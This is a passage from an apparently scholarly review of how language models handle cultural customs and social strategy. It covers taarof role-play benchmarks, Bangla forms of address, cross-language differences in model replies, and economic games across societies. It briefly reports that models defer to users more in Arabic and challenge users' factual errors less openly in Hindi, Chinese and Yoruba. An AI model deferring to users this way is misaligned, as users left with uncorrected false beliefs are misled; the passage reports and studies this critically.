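Across 115 features, the models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. On a separate set of six features about people moving or making sounds in unison, the best score was 0.54. Models did fairly well on features that a text stated plainly, such as the purpose of a ceremony, where the best models scored above 0.60. Scores were below 0.30 on features that called for interpretation, such as psychological discomfort.

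The task was also hard for people, and two human coders often disagreed on the six features about unison. Models generally did worse on the features that people disagreed about. Human coders missed about half of the features that were present but rarely reported ones that weren't, while most models reported too many. These false reports were more common with longer texts. Models may be reporting what rituals usually contain, which would be a form of stereotyping, or reacting to stray words, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

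The low scores probably understate what a careful user could achieve. Goodall and colleagues gave the models short definitions without worked examples, and a single expert had coded nearly all of the 115 features, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model will understand an unfamiliar society when given the right text.

### The same mistakes in people

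People make all three errors about one another. In an experiment on projection, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed thought 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused thought only 33% would. A model whose estimates for Ghana stay close to its own default makes a similar error.

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked Americans to answer a moral questionnaire as a typical liberal or a typical conservative, and people across the political spectrum exaggerated how far apart the two sides were. The individualism audit's reversed result for Japan may likewise come from an exaggerated idea of Japanese conformity. Psychologists have long observed a similar flattening in people, who see other groups as more uniform than their own.

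That last comparison is limited, because people usually recognize the variety within their own group. If models also understate the variety among Americans, as *Expressing Social Emotions* suggests, they don't represent any population the way its own members do. Even insiders are unreliable judges of their group's average. Terracciano and colleagues (2005) found that, across 49 cultures, people's beliefs about the personality of a typical member of their own culture did not match measured personality.

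A fair test of a model's estimates would compare them with those of the people a user might otherwise ask, such as Canadians estimating the values of Moroccans. Models may do well in that comparison, but the errors of different models are more correlated than those of different people. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another and 0.47 with people's ratings.

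van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, report even closer agreement. They compared what people in nine countries considered most important in their culture with what three models emphasized about it, and the models' errors had correlations of about 0.97. Much of this probably comes from the method. People gave short answers, nearly half of which concerned buildings and other physical places, while the models wrote long descriptions that covered a bit of everything. Any long description would differ from the survey in much the same way. The lower figures for emotions are better evidence that models share mistakes, and they are high enough to make a second chatbot a poor check on what the first one says about Morocco.

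## Acting on unwritten rules of conversation

Accurate estimates don't show that a model can follow a custom itself, so the most direct test of tacit social strategy is to have the model act the custom out. One of the most thorough tests of this kind concerns taarof, the Iranian code of ritual courtesy.

### Taarof

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner who takes the words literally will thank the driver and get out. An Iranian will usually recognize the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying, as the driver expects. The sentence has the form of an offer but works more like a compliment. The wording alone doesn't show whether the offer is meant literally, so the passenger has to judge from the situation, including that the driver earns a living from fares.

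Taarof covers much more than offers. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof* gives the anthropologist William Beeman's definition, "the active, ritualized realization of differential status in interaction." This means that people act out differences in rank by raising the other person and lowering themselves, partly through their choice of words. A speaker can replace the ordinary Persian word for "I" with one that literally means "servant", and can call someone else's giving a mercy or a kindness. People also use gestures, such as letting someone else go through a door first, as well as lavish offers and polite refusals.

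Shopping involves taarof too. When asked the price of a necklace, jewellers often reply that it isn't worthy of the customer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the Persian world of ‘ta’arof’* (2015), and customers know to ask again. A merchant selling watermelons who says "Just take one!" doesn't mean it.

Even Iranians often find it hard to tell a sincere offer from a ritual one. Encyclopaedia Iranica adds that people can use taarof to get what they want. By "getting the lower hand", a person appeals to the other's duty to be generous, which makes a request hard to refuse. Taarof is a good example of tacit social strategy because the same skill serves both courtesy and influence.

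### Five models and three groups of people

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested language models on taarof with TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios. Each scenario gives a place, two roles, some background and a line of speech, and the model must reply in character. In one, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office whose boss, getting up for coffee, asks if the employee wants some. The employee is expected to decline at first.

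In about 30% of the scenarios, taarof would be out of place. In one, an employee who has brought a traditional tea for everyone at a meeting offers some to the chief executive, played by the model. Declining could seem disrespectful, so the model should accept. Without scenarios like this, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

The researchers took the expected replies from academic studies and cultural guides, and five native Persian speakers reviewed them. GPT-4 wrote two variations on each original scenario and later judged whether each reply met the expectation. Its judgments matched human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

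The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, eleven were not Iranian, and eleven were heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from their family while living where another language dominates.

| Who replied | Correct where custom calls for taarof | Correct where taarof is out of place |
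|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Language models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

Someone who has never heard of taarof and accepts every offer will get most of the scenarios in the last column right by accident, so the models' high scores there don't show that they know when taarof is out of place. The models did about as well as the non-Iranians on both scores.

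Native speakers did not give the expected reply in nearly one in five of the scenarios that called for taarof, so 100% is not a sensible target. Some of the expected replies are probably too rigid, because they come from rules written for outsiders. One source is Cultural Atlas' *Iranian Culture*, an English-language guide that advises visitors to "protest politely" each time a host offers another serving, then accept.

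TaarofBench therefore covers mainly the part of taarof that people have put into words. It also scores a single reply, so a model never has to judge when to stop refusing. These limits make the low scores more striking, because the models didn't follow rules that are available in English on the open web.

### Polite replies that break the rules

A reply can be polite by general standards and still violate taarof. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, Intel's politeness classifier. It rated 84.5% of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations, so a developer who measured only politeness would miss the problem. When a co-worker offered to share lunch, for example, Llama 3 replied, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." Few Americans would object, but in the Iranian scenario the guest should have declined first.

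All the models did best on gifts. Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also include refusing a gift at first, so models have probably seen more examples of it. They had the most trouble with making requests and responding to compliments. In one scenario, an opponent praises a footballer who has just scored the winning goal. Llama 3, answering as the footballer, thanked the opponent and said its team deserved the victory, when it should have played down the achievement.

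Some replies were right for the wrong reason. In a restaurant scenario, GPT-4o insisted on paying a female friend's bill because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". The model had not been told it was playing a man, and the custom applies to friends of either sex. To test how common this was, the researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender. GPT-4o met expectations in 43.6% of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. Claude's scores were 46.4% and 32.7%.

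Iranians may use more taarof with women, so part of this difference could be realistic. But old-fashioned chivalry also leads a man to insist on paying, and several non-Iranian participants gave it as their reason for doing so. A score based on what the model offers to do can't distinguish chivalry from taarof, so the scores may overstate how much the models had learned about taarof.

### The same scenarios in Persian

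The most important result for tacit strategy is that the models scored higher on scenarios that called for taarof when the researchers translated them into Persian. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, while GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The models had no further training between the two tests. If the gains are real, the larger models had already learned much of the skill but were not using it in English.

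The English prompts already set the scene in Iran. Removing that detail made little difference to the three larger models, though Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5. In the mixture formula, writing in Persian seems to have given Iranian habits much more weight than naming Iran in English did. One possible reason is that English text set in Iran is often written by or for foreigners, and its characters may talk like English speakers. The prompts also required replies in English, and an Iranian speaking English might well use less taarof.

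Another possible explanation is that the Persian wording itself prompts the correct reply. A translator may render "You are my guest" as a stock phrase from taarof, and a model may have learned the stock reply, just as English speakers learn to follow "thank you" with "you're welcome". The model would then be responding without judging the situation. Knowing such formulas would still be part of the skill, since Iranians rely on them too, but it would help less in scenarios without one, such as a family discussion in which a young guest should let older relatives speak first.

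Persian might also make models more deferential. Suppose a model declines 37% of offers in English and 69% in Persian, regardless of the situation. Its score would rise by 32 points where it should decline and fall by 32 points where it should accept. Gohari Sadr and colleagues discuss the effect of language only for scenarios that call for taarof, where greater deference and better judgment would both raise the score. They also report no separate check of GPT-4's verdicts on Persian replies. The gains are good evidence that language changes how models behave, but weaker evidence that it helps them judge when taarof is appropriate.

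A different experiment supports the idea that models often have cultural knowledge they don't use. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) planted hints about the user's country in conversations, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac. The user then asked a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed, and the model had to choose a suitable unit. When asked directly where the user came from, models were right about 80% of the time after one hint and nearly always after two, but they were much less reliable at choosing the matching unit. Telling models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of this gap for the larger ones.

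Reasoning may help less with social norms than with units, which are much simpler because nearly everyone in a country uses the same ones. *CCBENCH* (2026) tested whether models adapt health advice to norms that users reveal only indirectly, and found limited gains from prompting them to reason about culture. The models did well when a user seemed to reject a non-Western norm but rarely adapted when a user seemed to follow one. Models show the same imbalance on TaarofBench, where they do best when their usual behaviour happens to be correct.

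Persian prompts seem to make a model's manners more Iranian, but Zahraei and colleagues found that prompting in local languages made models' estimates of survey answers less accurate. Both effects can occur because predicting a country's average survey answer and replying to a taxi driver draw on different kinds of text.

### Teaching a model taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach taarof to Llama 3. Adding 12 examples to the prompt raised its score on scenarios that called for taarof from 37.2% to 57.6%. They then trained two versions of the model on 532 labelled replies, one with supervised fine-tuning on good replies and the other with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which the model learns to favour a good reply over a bad one. They tested both on 105 scenarios not used in training.

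| Version of Llama 3 | Correct where custom calls for taarof | Correct where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

After DPO, the model came close to native speakers' score of 81.8% on scenarios where custom called for taarof. Its score on the other scenarios rose from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. However, the test included only 27 of those other scenarios, and the improvement amounts to two more correct replies.

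The 532 replies may be too few to teach a custom, so the training may have partly brought out knowledge that the model already had. It may also have taught a few simple rules, such as declining first and playing down praise. The benchmark uses the same 30 or so kinds of taarof throughout, so a model could apply those rules to new settings without understanding the rest of the custom. A stronger test would train a model on offers of food and then check whether it handled compliments better.

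The supervised version was right on 93.5% of the training scenarios that called for taarof but only 59.0% of the new ones, so it had largely memorized particular cases. The DPO version did better on the new scenarios than on its training scenarios, where it scored 68.4%, which suggests that luck or an easier test set helped. The 105 test scenarios come from only 35 originals, each with two variations, so the results are less certain than they would be with 105 independent scenarios.

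Some replies show that the learning could be shallow. In one scenario, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema, and one offers to pay. Before training, the model proposed splitting the cost. After DPO, it refused the offer, saying "You're a guest in our home", and GPT-4 marked the reply as correct. The model had learned to insist on paying but not which reasons make sense at a cinema. The trained models also missed subtler rules. When an older relative asked where the family should go for New Year, the supervised model, playing a young guest, suggested a firework display instead of letting others decide.

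### Too much respect in Bangla

Models sometimes make social mistakes other than defaulting to Western directness. Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, has three words for "you". *Apni* is the respectful form for elders, officials and strangers, *tumi* is for peers and many younger people, and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children. The wrong choice can sound rude or distant even in a grammatical sentence.

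*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose the right form of address. It put 1,719 questions about address, kinship and social customs, all written in Bangla by native speakers, to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Most models were far more likely to choose a "you" that was too respectful than one that was too familiar. Their mistakes were concentrated in informal settings and in exchanges where an older person was speaking to a younger one.

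Sijan and colleagues suspect that the training text is the cause, because the Bangla that developers can easily collect is mostly formal. A model trained on many official notices and few family arguments will have seen *apni* much more often than *tui*. Post-training could have the same effect if raters mark down rudeness more than stiffness, and the study can't separate these causes. Either way, writing in the local language was not enough to make the models follow local manners. If Persian prompts work better for taarof, that may be partly because the formal habits models pick up from text happen to suit it.

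The models also treated matters of judgment as if they had one right answer. For 157 of the 590 questions about pronouns, native speakers accepted two forms. Sijan and colleagues could read the probabilities that six of the models gave to the options, and five of the six typically put almost all the probability on one pronoun, whether or not another was acceptable. Their conduct flattens real variation in usage, since people who know each other well may switch between *tumi* and *tui* with their mood.

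The best models did well overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable form of address 81.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right response to 86.7% of the questions on customs such as hospitality and refusals. Because these questions were multiple choice, they tested whether a model could recognize a suitable reply, which is easier than producing one.

### Everyday conversations in different languages

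The language of a prompt also affects a model's replies in ordinary use, when nobody has asked it to play a role. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages that people use most with Claude. Claude labelled the values expressed in its replies, and the researchers compared these across languages, allowing for differences in the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

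Claude replied most warmly in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to joke, use polite language and praise people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It deferred to users most in Arabic. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore get different impressions of how good the plan is.

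Anthropic offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or its training may have been more effective in languages with more data. A simple contrast between WEIRD societies and the rest doesn't easily explain Russian's place beside English. Since Claude also did the labelling, some of the differences could come from how it recognizes warmth in each language.

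Correcting someone's mistake is a harder test of manners, because it can embarrass them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond when a user's question contains a factual error. It found that four of seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted the error openly less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. When models did object in those three languages, they mostly objected indirectly.

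The paper notes that this fits the common description of Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba speakers as more indirect. The models may have learned this indirectness from them, but the models may also be worse at noticing errors in languages they know less well. Even if the models are imitating these speakers correctly, a user who misses the hint will go on believing something false.

Models are direct in their own refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of the refusals it studied were explicit and that none contained a hedge. In only 3% of cases did models explain themselves before refusing, as people often do to soften a refusal. Developers have good reason to want clear refusals of dangerous requests, so these results are little evidence of how a model would decline a social offer, such as a second helping of food. But they show that post-training can give a model a style of refusal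 quite unlike the one people use with each other.

### Newer models

The five models in TaarofBench date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones, so evidence on whether the gap has closed comes from other customs. The most encouraging evidence is in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on behaviour in 22 Arab countries, from business dress to public affection. Another language model scored the replies for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5.

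| Model | Prompts in English | Prompts in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.23 | 3.13 |
| Jais-adapted 7B | 3.41 | 3.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.41 | 3.89 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.75 | 4.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.80 | 4.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.91 | 4.87 |

The larger and mostly newer models at the bottom of the table score close to the maximum, and their scores barely change in Arabic. If their scores are accurate, these models no longer need the local language as a cue. Further training on cultural preferences also usually improved the small models. Jais, which is built for Arabic, rose from 3.40 to 4.24 in Arabic after DPO.

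But the judge's scores for manners may have depended as much on how well the responses were written. The judge also scored general quality, and for the small models the two scores rose or fell together in nearly every comparison. The norms came from English-language sources such as travel blogs and embassy advice. Native speakers checked the test items and rejected 15% of the original candidates, so the remaining norms are probably accurate, but they are still mostly customs that outsiders had noticed.

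Language models can also be poor judges of fine social distinctions. *LoCar* (2026), which presents a test of Korean in-car assistants, found that language models acting as judges often confused two neighbouring levels of politeness. Their agreement with people rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when a simple program checked the verb endings. A program can catch these mistakes because Korean marks the levels in its grammar, but a similar check for whether an Iranian refusal sounds sincere would be much harder to write.

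Models did less well on a test based on people's judgments of acceptable replies. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), models chose one of five replies, and a choice counted as correct if it fell within the range that people from the country accepted. GPT-4.1 scored 70.8% for the United States, 60.4% for Japan and Nigeria, 56.3% for the Netherlands, 54.2% for China and India, and 47.9% for Korea. The Dutch result fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that models do best in Western cultures. However, the percentages are consistent with 48 questions per country, so the Netherlands trails Japan by only two questions, while Korea trails the United States by eleven.

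Newer models have probably closed much of the gap on customs that people have written down, at least when a prompt names the country and asks for a single reply. There is much less evidence of progress on exchanges that last several turns, such as those in which a guest has to recognize that the host's third offer is the one to accept.

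## Bargaining, cooperation and deception across cultures

By custom, a taxi passenger in Tehran insists on paying, and the driver's reaction is easy to predict. Bargaining is harder because the best move depends on how the other person will respond. A low first offer for a carpet may start a friendly haggle in one market and end the conversation in another, so buyers need to know how local sellers react as well as how to be polite. Economists study such choices with simple games played for real money, and the results vary widely between societies.

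### Offers and refusals in 15 small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provides a sum of money for two anonymous players to divide. One player, the proposer, offers part of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, but if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. The dictator game is the same except that the responder can't refuse, so fear of refusal can't explain what the proposer gives.

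University students most often offer half in the ultimatum game, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, they most often give nothing. These results varied little between students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Jerusalem. In 1996, however, Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered much less than students in the ultimatum game and almost never refused.

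*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes the larger project that followed. Researchers with experience of each community ran the ultimatum game with 564 pairs of players in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The stakes were worth at least a day's wages. The table shows some of the results.

| Society | Average offer | Refusals of all offers | Refusals of offers up to 20% |
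|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | no such offers |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The highest average offer, 57%, came from the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews of people from different families. The Gnau and their neighbours the Au refused offers above half about as often as those below half. The usual explanation is that in their societies, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

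People tended to offer more in societies where they traded in markets more often and worked more with people outside their families. A player's age, sex, education and wealth did not consistently predict offers. The player's society accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so people within a society also differed a lot.

The way researchers ran the game varied by place. One explained it to the Aché by comparing it to how they share the fat of game animals, and another used cigarettes instead of money. But offers still differed widely when the researcher and the instructions were the same. In the games Henrich ran, offers averaged 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche of Chile and 48% among students in Los Angeles.

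### The best offer depends on who receives it

A proposer who wants to earn as much as possible should choose the offer with the highest expected income:

expected income = (total − offer) × chance that the responder accepts

In an invented example, people in two towns bargain over how to split 100 coins. People in one town often refuse low offers, while people in the other accept any offer.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance in the strict town | Expected income there | Income in the easygoing town |
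|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 18 | 90 |
| 20 | 40% | 32 | 80 |
| 30 | 60% | 42 | 70 |
| 40 | 90% | 54 | 60 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

The best offer is 40 in the strict town and 10 in the easygoing one. A visitor from the strict town who offers 40 in the easygoing one earns 60 coins instead of 90. A visitor from the easygoing town who offers 10 in the strict one does worse, earning 18 coins on average instead of 54. Offering 40 in the easygoing town is wasteful only if the two players never meet again, since generosity to a future trading partner may bring gains later.

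Henrich and colleagues also used the refusals they recorded to calculate which offer would have earned the most. In every society where they could do this, the average offer was higher than that, though the two were close among the Hadza and one group of Sangu farmers in Tanzania. People may have offered more to avoid the embarrassment of a refusal, or because they didn't know how much would be enough.

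Their uncertainty is a problem for anyone who learns social strategy from records of what people did, including a language model. Of the 51 Aché offers, only two were for 20% or less. A model that read about all 51 could learn to make a typical Aché offer but would have almost no evidence of what happens after a low one. Where everyone follows a rule, the consequences of breaking it seldom appear in the record, although gossip and fiction may describe them.

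### Punishing people who cooperate

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared fund that benefits everyone. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had groups of four students play this game for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, and each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. A player who contributed a token lost 0.6, while the other three gained 1.2 between them. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 32 tokens. If one player kept everything while the others contributed everything, that player earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

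In a second version, players saw what the others had contributed and could fine them anonymously. Each token a player spent on a fine took three from the target. In earlier experiments in the United States and western Europe, fines had raised contributions because players used them against people who contributed little.

Herrmann and colleagues ran both versions with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The table shows average contributions out of 20 in ten of them.

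| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Fines nearly doubled contributions in Boston but did not raise them in Muscat, Riyadh or Athens. Students in those three cities spent the most on fining people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. People contributed less in cities where antisocial punishment was more common (a rank correlation of −0.90).

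Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players could not see who had fined them, but they could guess that it was a high contributor, and across all the cities, players who had just been fined punished high contributors more. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and in those where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. Some players may have resented high contributors for making them look selfish.

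The results don't divide neatly into WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. Those from Seoul and Chengdu resemble Melbourne's, and the lowest contributions came from a city in the European Union. All the players were students, so the wider populations may differ more, or in other ways.

The experiment shows how sensible advice can fail in another culture. Many advice columns recommend confronting a colleague who doesn't do their share, which assumes that the colleague will be ashamed and that others will approve. In a group like those in Athens, the person who complains may be the next target. The parallel is only rough, because an anonymous fine is much cruder than an informal talk with a colleague.

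### Synthetic Cultural Agents

Language models could be useful here if they could predict how people in a particular society would play. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) tested whether they can in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, using what they call Synthetic Cultural Agents. They chose six small-scale societies: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. For each society, software searched the web for its characteristics, collected the text of the pages and picked out the most relevant passages. A language model turned these into a profile covering subjects such as kinship, economic life and values. GPT-3.5 then received the profile with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the society.

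The agents played the dictator and ultimatum games for $10, described as a day's wage. Each agent said yes or no to every split from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, rather than naming an amount, and answered each question 100 times. The answers differed between societies by more than chance would explain. The Machiguenga and Tsimané agents, whose societies cooperate mainly within families, were more willing to keep everything as dictators than the Aché agent was. The Hadza agent refused more low offers than the Machiguenga agent, as real Hadza do. González Bonorino and colleagues concluded that the agents' behaviour qualitatively resembled that of real people.

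A table in the appendix to the revised version of *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations* lists the agents' refusals of 10% and 20% offers beside the field results. The counts also let readers check how closely the two match.

| Society | People's refusals of offers up to 20% | Agent's refusals of 10% and 20% offers |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 9 of 21 | 173 of 200 |
| Machiguenga | 1 of 10 | 107 of 200 |
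| Tsimané | 0 of 5 | 149 of 200 |
| Aché | 0 of 2 | 158 of 200 |
| Orma | no such offers | 154 of 200 |

The Hadza have the highest refusal rate in both columns, but every agent refused far more often than the people it was supposed to represent. The field samples are small, but not small enough to explain the gap. According to the paper's text, the Hadza agent refused significantly more low offers than the Tsimané agent, but the paper's table of comparisons shows no significant difference.

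The agents did not accept generous offers reliably either. The Aché agent rejected an equal split 39 times out of 100, whereas real Aché players accepted all 51 offers they received, most of which were close to half. As proposers, the agents sometimes reversed the real differences between groups. Nearly three quarters of the real Machiguenga players offered 15% or 25%, among the lowest offers in the field studies. The Machiguenga agent agreed to offer 60% in 75 of 100 runs, more often than any other agent, and agreed to offer 20% in only seven.

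The dictator results are the hardest to interpret. A real dictator has to choose some division of the money, so an agent with one preferred split would have accepted it about 100 times. The Aché agent accepted 13 times in 1,100 answers, and all six agents together accepted only 178 of 6,600 splits. The prompt asked whether the agent accepted a proposed division but didn't explain what would happen if it refused. The finding that some agents were more selfish is based on about 20 agreements to give nothing, from agents that also rejected that split about 80 times.

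The agents may also have had access to the results they were supposed to predict. The Machiguenga experiment is well known in economics, so GPT-3.5's training text probably includes descriptions of it. The profiles drew on sources such as Wikipedia and National Geographic, which could also mention the games. The revised paper acknowledges that the test does not meet the usual standard that the answers be absent from the training data. It also calls the work a proof of concept, a more modest claim than the earlier version made.

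But if the agents had remembered the published results well, they would have made fewer mistakes. Some of their explanations suggest that they took general descriptions too literally. The Hadza agent refused $6 out of $10 because receiving more than the proposer would conflict with its people's belief in equality. Real Hadza have a strong sharing ethic, but in the dictator game they gave only about 20% on average, which is less than most readers would expect from a profile that emphasizes sharing.

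González Bonorino and colleagues suggest a better test: profiling a society before anyone has run the games there. The Yanomami agent already provides a prediction to check. It gave almost nothing as a dictator and, as a responder, refused about 91% of offers between 10% and 30%. An easier check would be to give an agent the profile of an invented society, or to attach a real society's name to another's profile. If the agent's choices followed the name rather than the profile, it would be relying on what it had already read about that society.

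In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o-mini play public goods games under conditions already tested on people, such as renaming the game or announcing contributions publicly. The model usually reproduced the direction of the human effect but often exaggerated its size. It also reproduced two effects that psychologists had studied only in other games, so it was not just repeating published results for public goods games. The experiment did not compare cultures, but it suggests that simulations are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size.

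*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models playing dictator games often showed a strong preference for fairness, but that their choices also depended significantly on the system prompt, the background text that a developer places before the conversation. The Synthetic Cultural Agents received their profiles in the system prompt, so some of the differences between them could come from how a profile was written rather than from the society it described.

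### The same games in different languages

Researchers can also look for cultural differences by changing the language in which a model plays, without describing a society. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. Every possible pairing of four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic played each of three games 30 times in each language. One game was a version of the ultimatum game in which the players could talk over several rounds.

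| Language | Average first offer out of 100 | Rate of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |

The lower acceptance rates in Punjabi and Gujarati were statistically significant, as were the lower first offers in Punjabi. In a buyer-seller game, language made no significant difference to who got the better price. In the third game, where players exchanged two kinds of resource, they traded about 16% more in the Indian languages than in English but ended up with almost the same amounts.

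Differences in the instructions may explain part of the contrast with English. The Indian-language prompts included "You speak and bargain only in [language]" and "Negotiate accordingly", while the English prompts had no such line. A model might bargain harder just because the prompt mentioned bargaining. That can't explain why Punjabi offers were lower than Hindi and Gujarati ones, since all three languages had the same line. The Punjabi result also persisted when Sinha and colleagues reworded the prompt or wrote it in the local script.

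The difference may not be cultural. Models have seen less Punjabi and Gujarati than Hindi or English, and a model that understands a language less well may misread an offer or need more rounds to agree. The games also compared models only with models, not with Punjabi speakers. If Punjabi speakers don't open with lower offers than Gujarati speakers do, the model's lower opening offers in Punjabi don't reflect how the two groups bargain.

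In public goods games, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation among models started at roughly 40% to 60% but collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English. It suggests that models interpret an early free rider more pessimistically in Vietnamese. But there were only six to ten runs per model, so a few bad starts could account for much of the difference. The same pattern would also appear if the models followed the Vietnamese instructions less well.

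The largest of these experiments gives the strongest reason for caution. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, play 10,000 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. In each round, both players get a penalty of 2 if they both cooperate and 6 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets a penalty of 10 and the other gets none. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

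The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the incentives, because the penalties stay in the same proportion to each other. Yet it changed how often the models cooperated, sometimes in opposite directions for different models, and the size of the change depended strongly on the language. When every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more after the prompt called them selfish than after it called them cooperative.

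No theory of national character predicts that result. The models seem to react to the form of the numbers and the wording as well as to the situation, so a difference between languages could easily be an accident of presentation. The translations were also not equivalent, because the Arabic and Chinese versions described the outcomes as penalties but told the models to maximize a reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five languages as different prompts rather than versions of the same prompt.

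These experiments are good evidence that language changes how models bargain and cooperate, but weak evidence that models play as the speakers of each language do. A convincing test would have native speakers play the same game with the same instructions, then check whether the model's changes between languages match theirs. It would also vary the stakes, to check whether a difference between Arabic and French disappears when the amounts are in cents rather than dollars.

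### Which lies are acceptable

A carpet buyer who falsely claims to have seen the same rug for half the price may be telling a serious lie or bargaining in the ordinary way, depending on the market. Most societies condemn lying in general but differ over which false statements count as harmless and whom one may deceive.

Children already show such differences. In experiments published in 2007, Genyue Fu, Fen Xu and colleagues gave Chinese and Canadian children aged 7 to 11 stories in which a lie would help a group but harm one person, or the reverse. Children in both countries recognized the lies as lies. The Chinese children were more willing to lie for the group, and the Canadian children for the individual.

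Adults differ too. In the World Values Survey, people rate whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are ever justified, on a scale where 10 means never. Average answers ranged from 6.91 to 9.79 in the countries that Herrmann and colleagues studied. In 2016, Gächter and Jonathan Schulz reported an experiment on conduct in 23 countries. Students rolled a die in private and earned money according to the number they reported, so they could cheat undetected. Average claims were higher in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, but many people seemed to bend the truth rather than claim the maximum.

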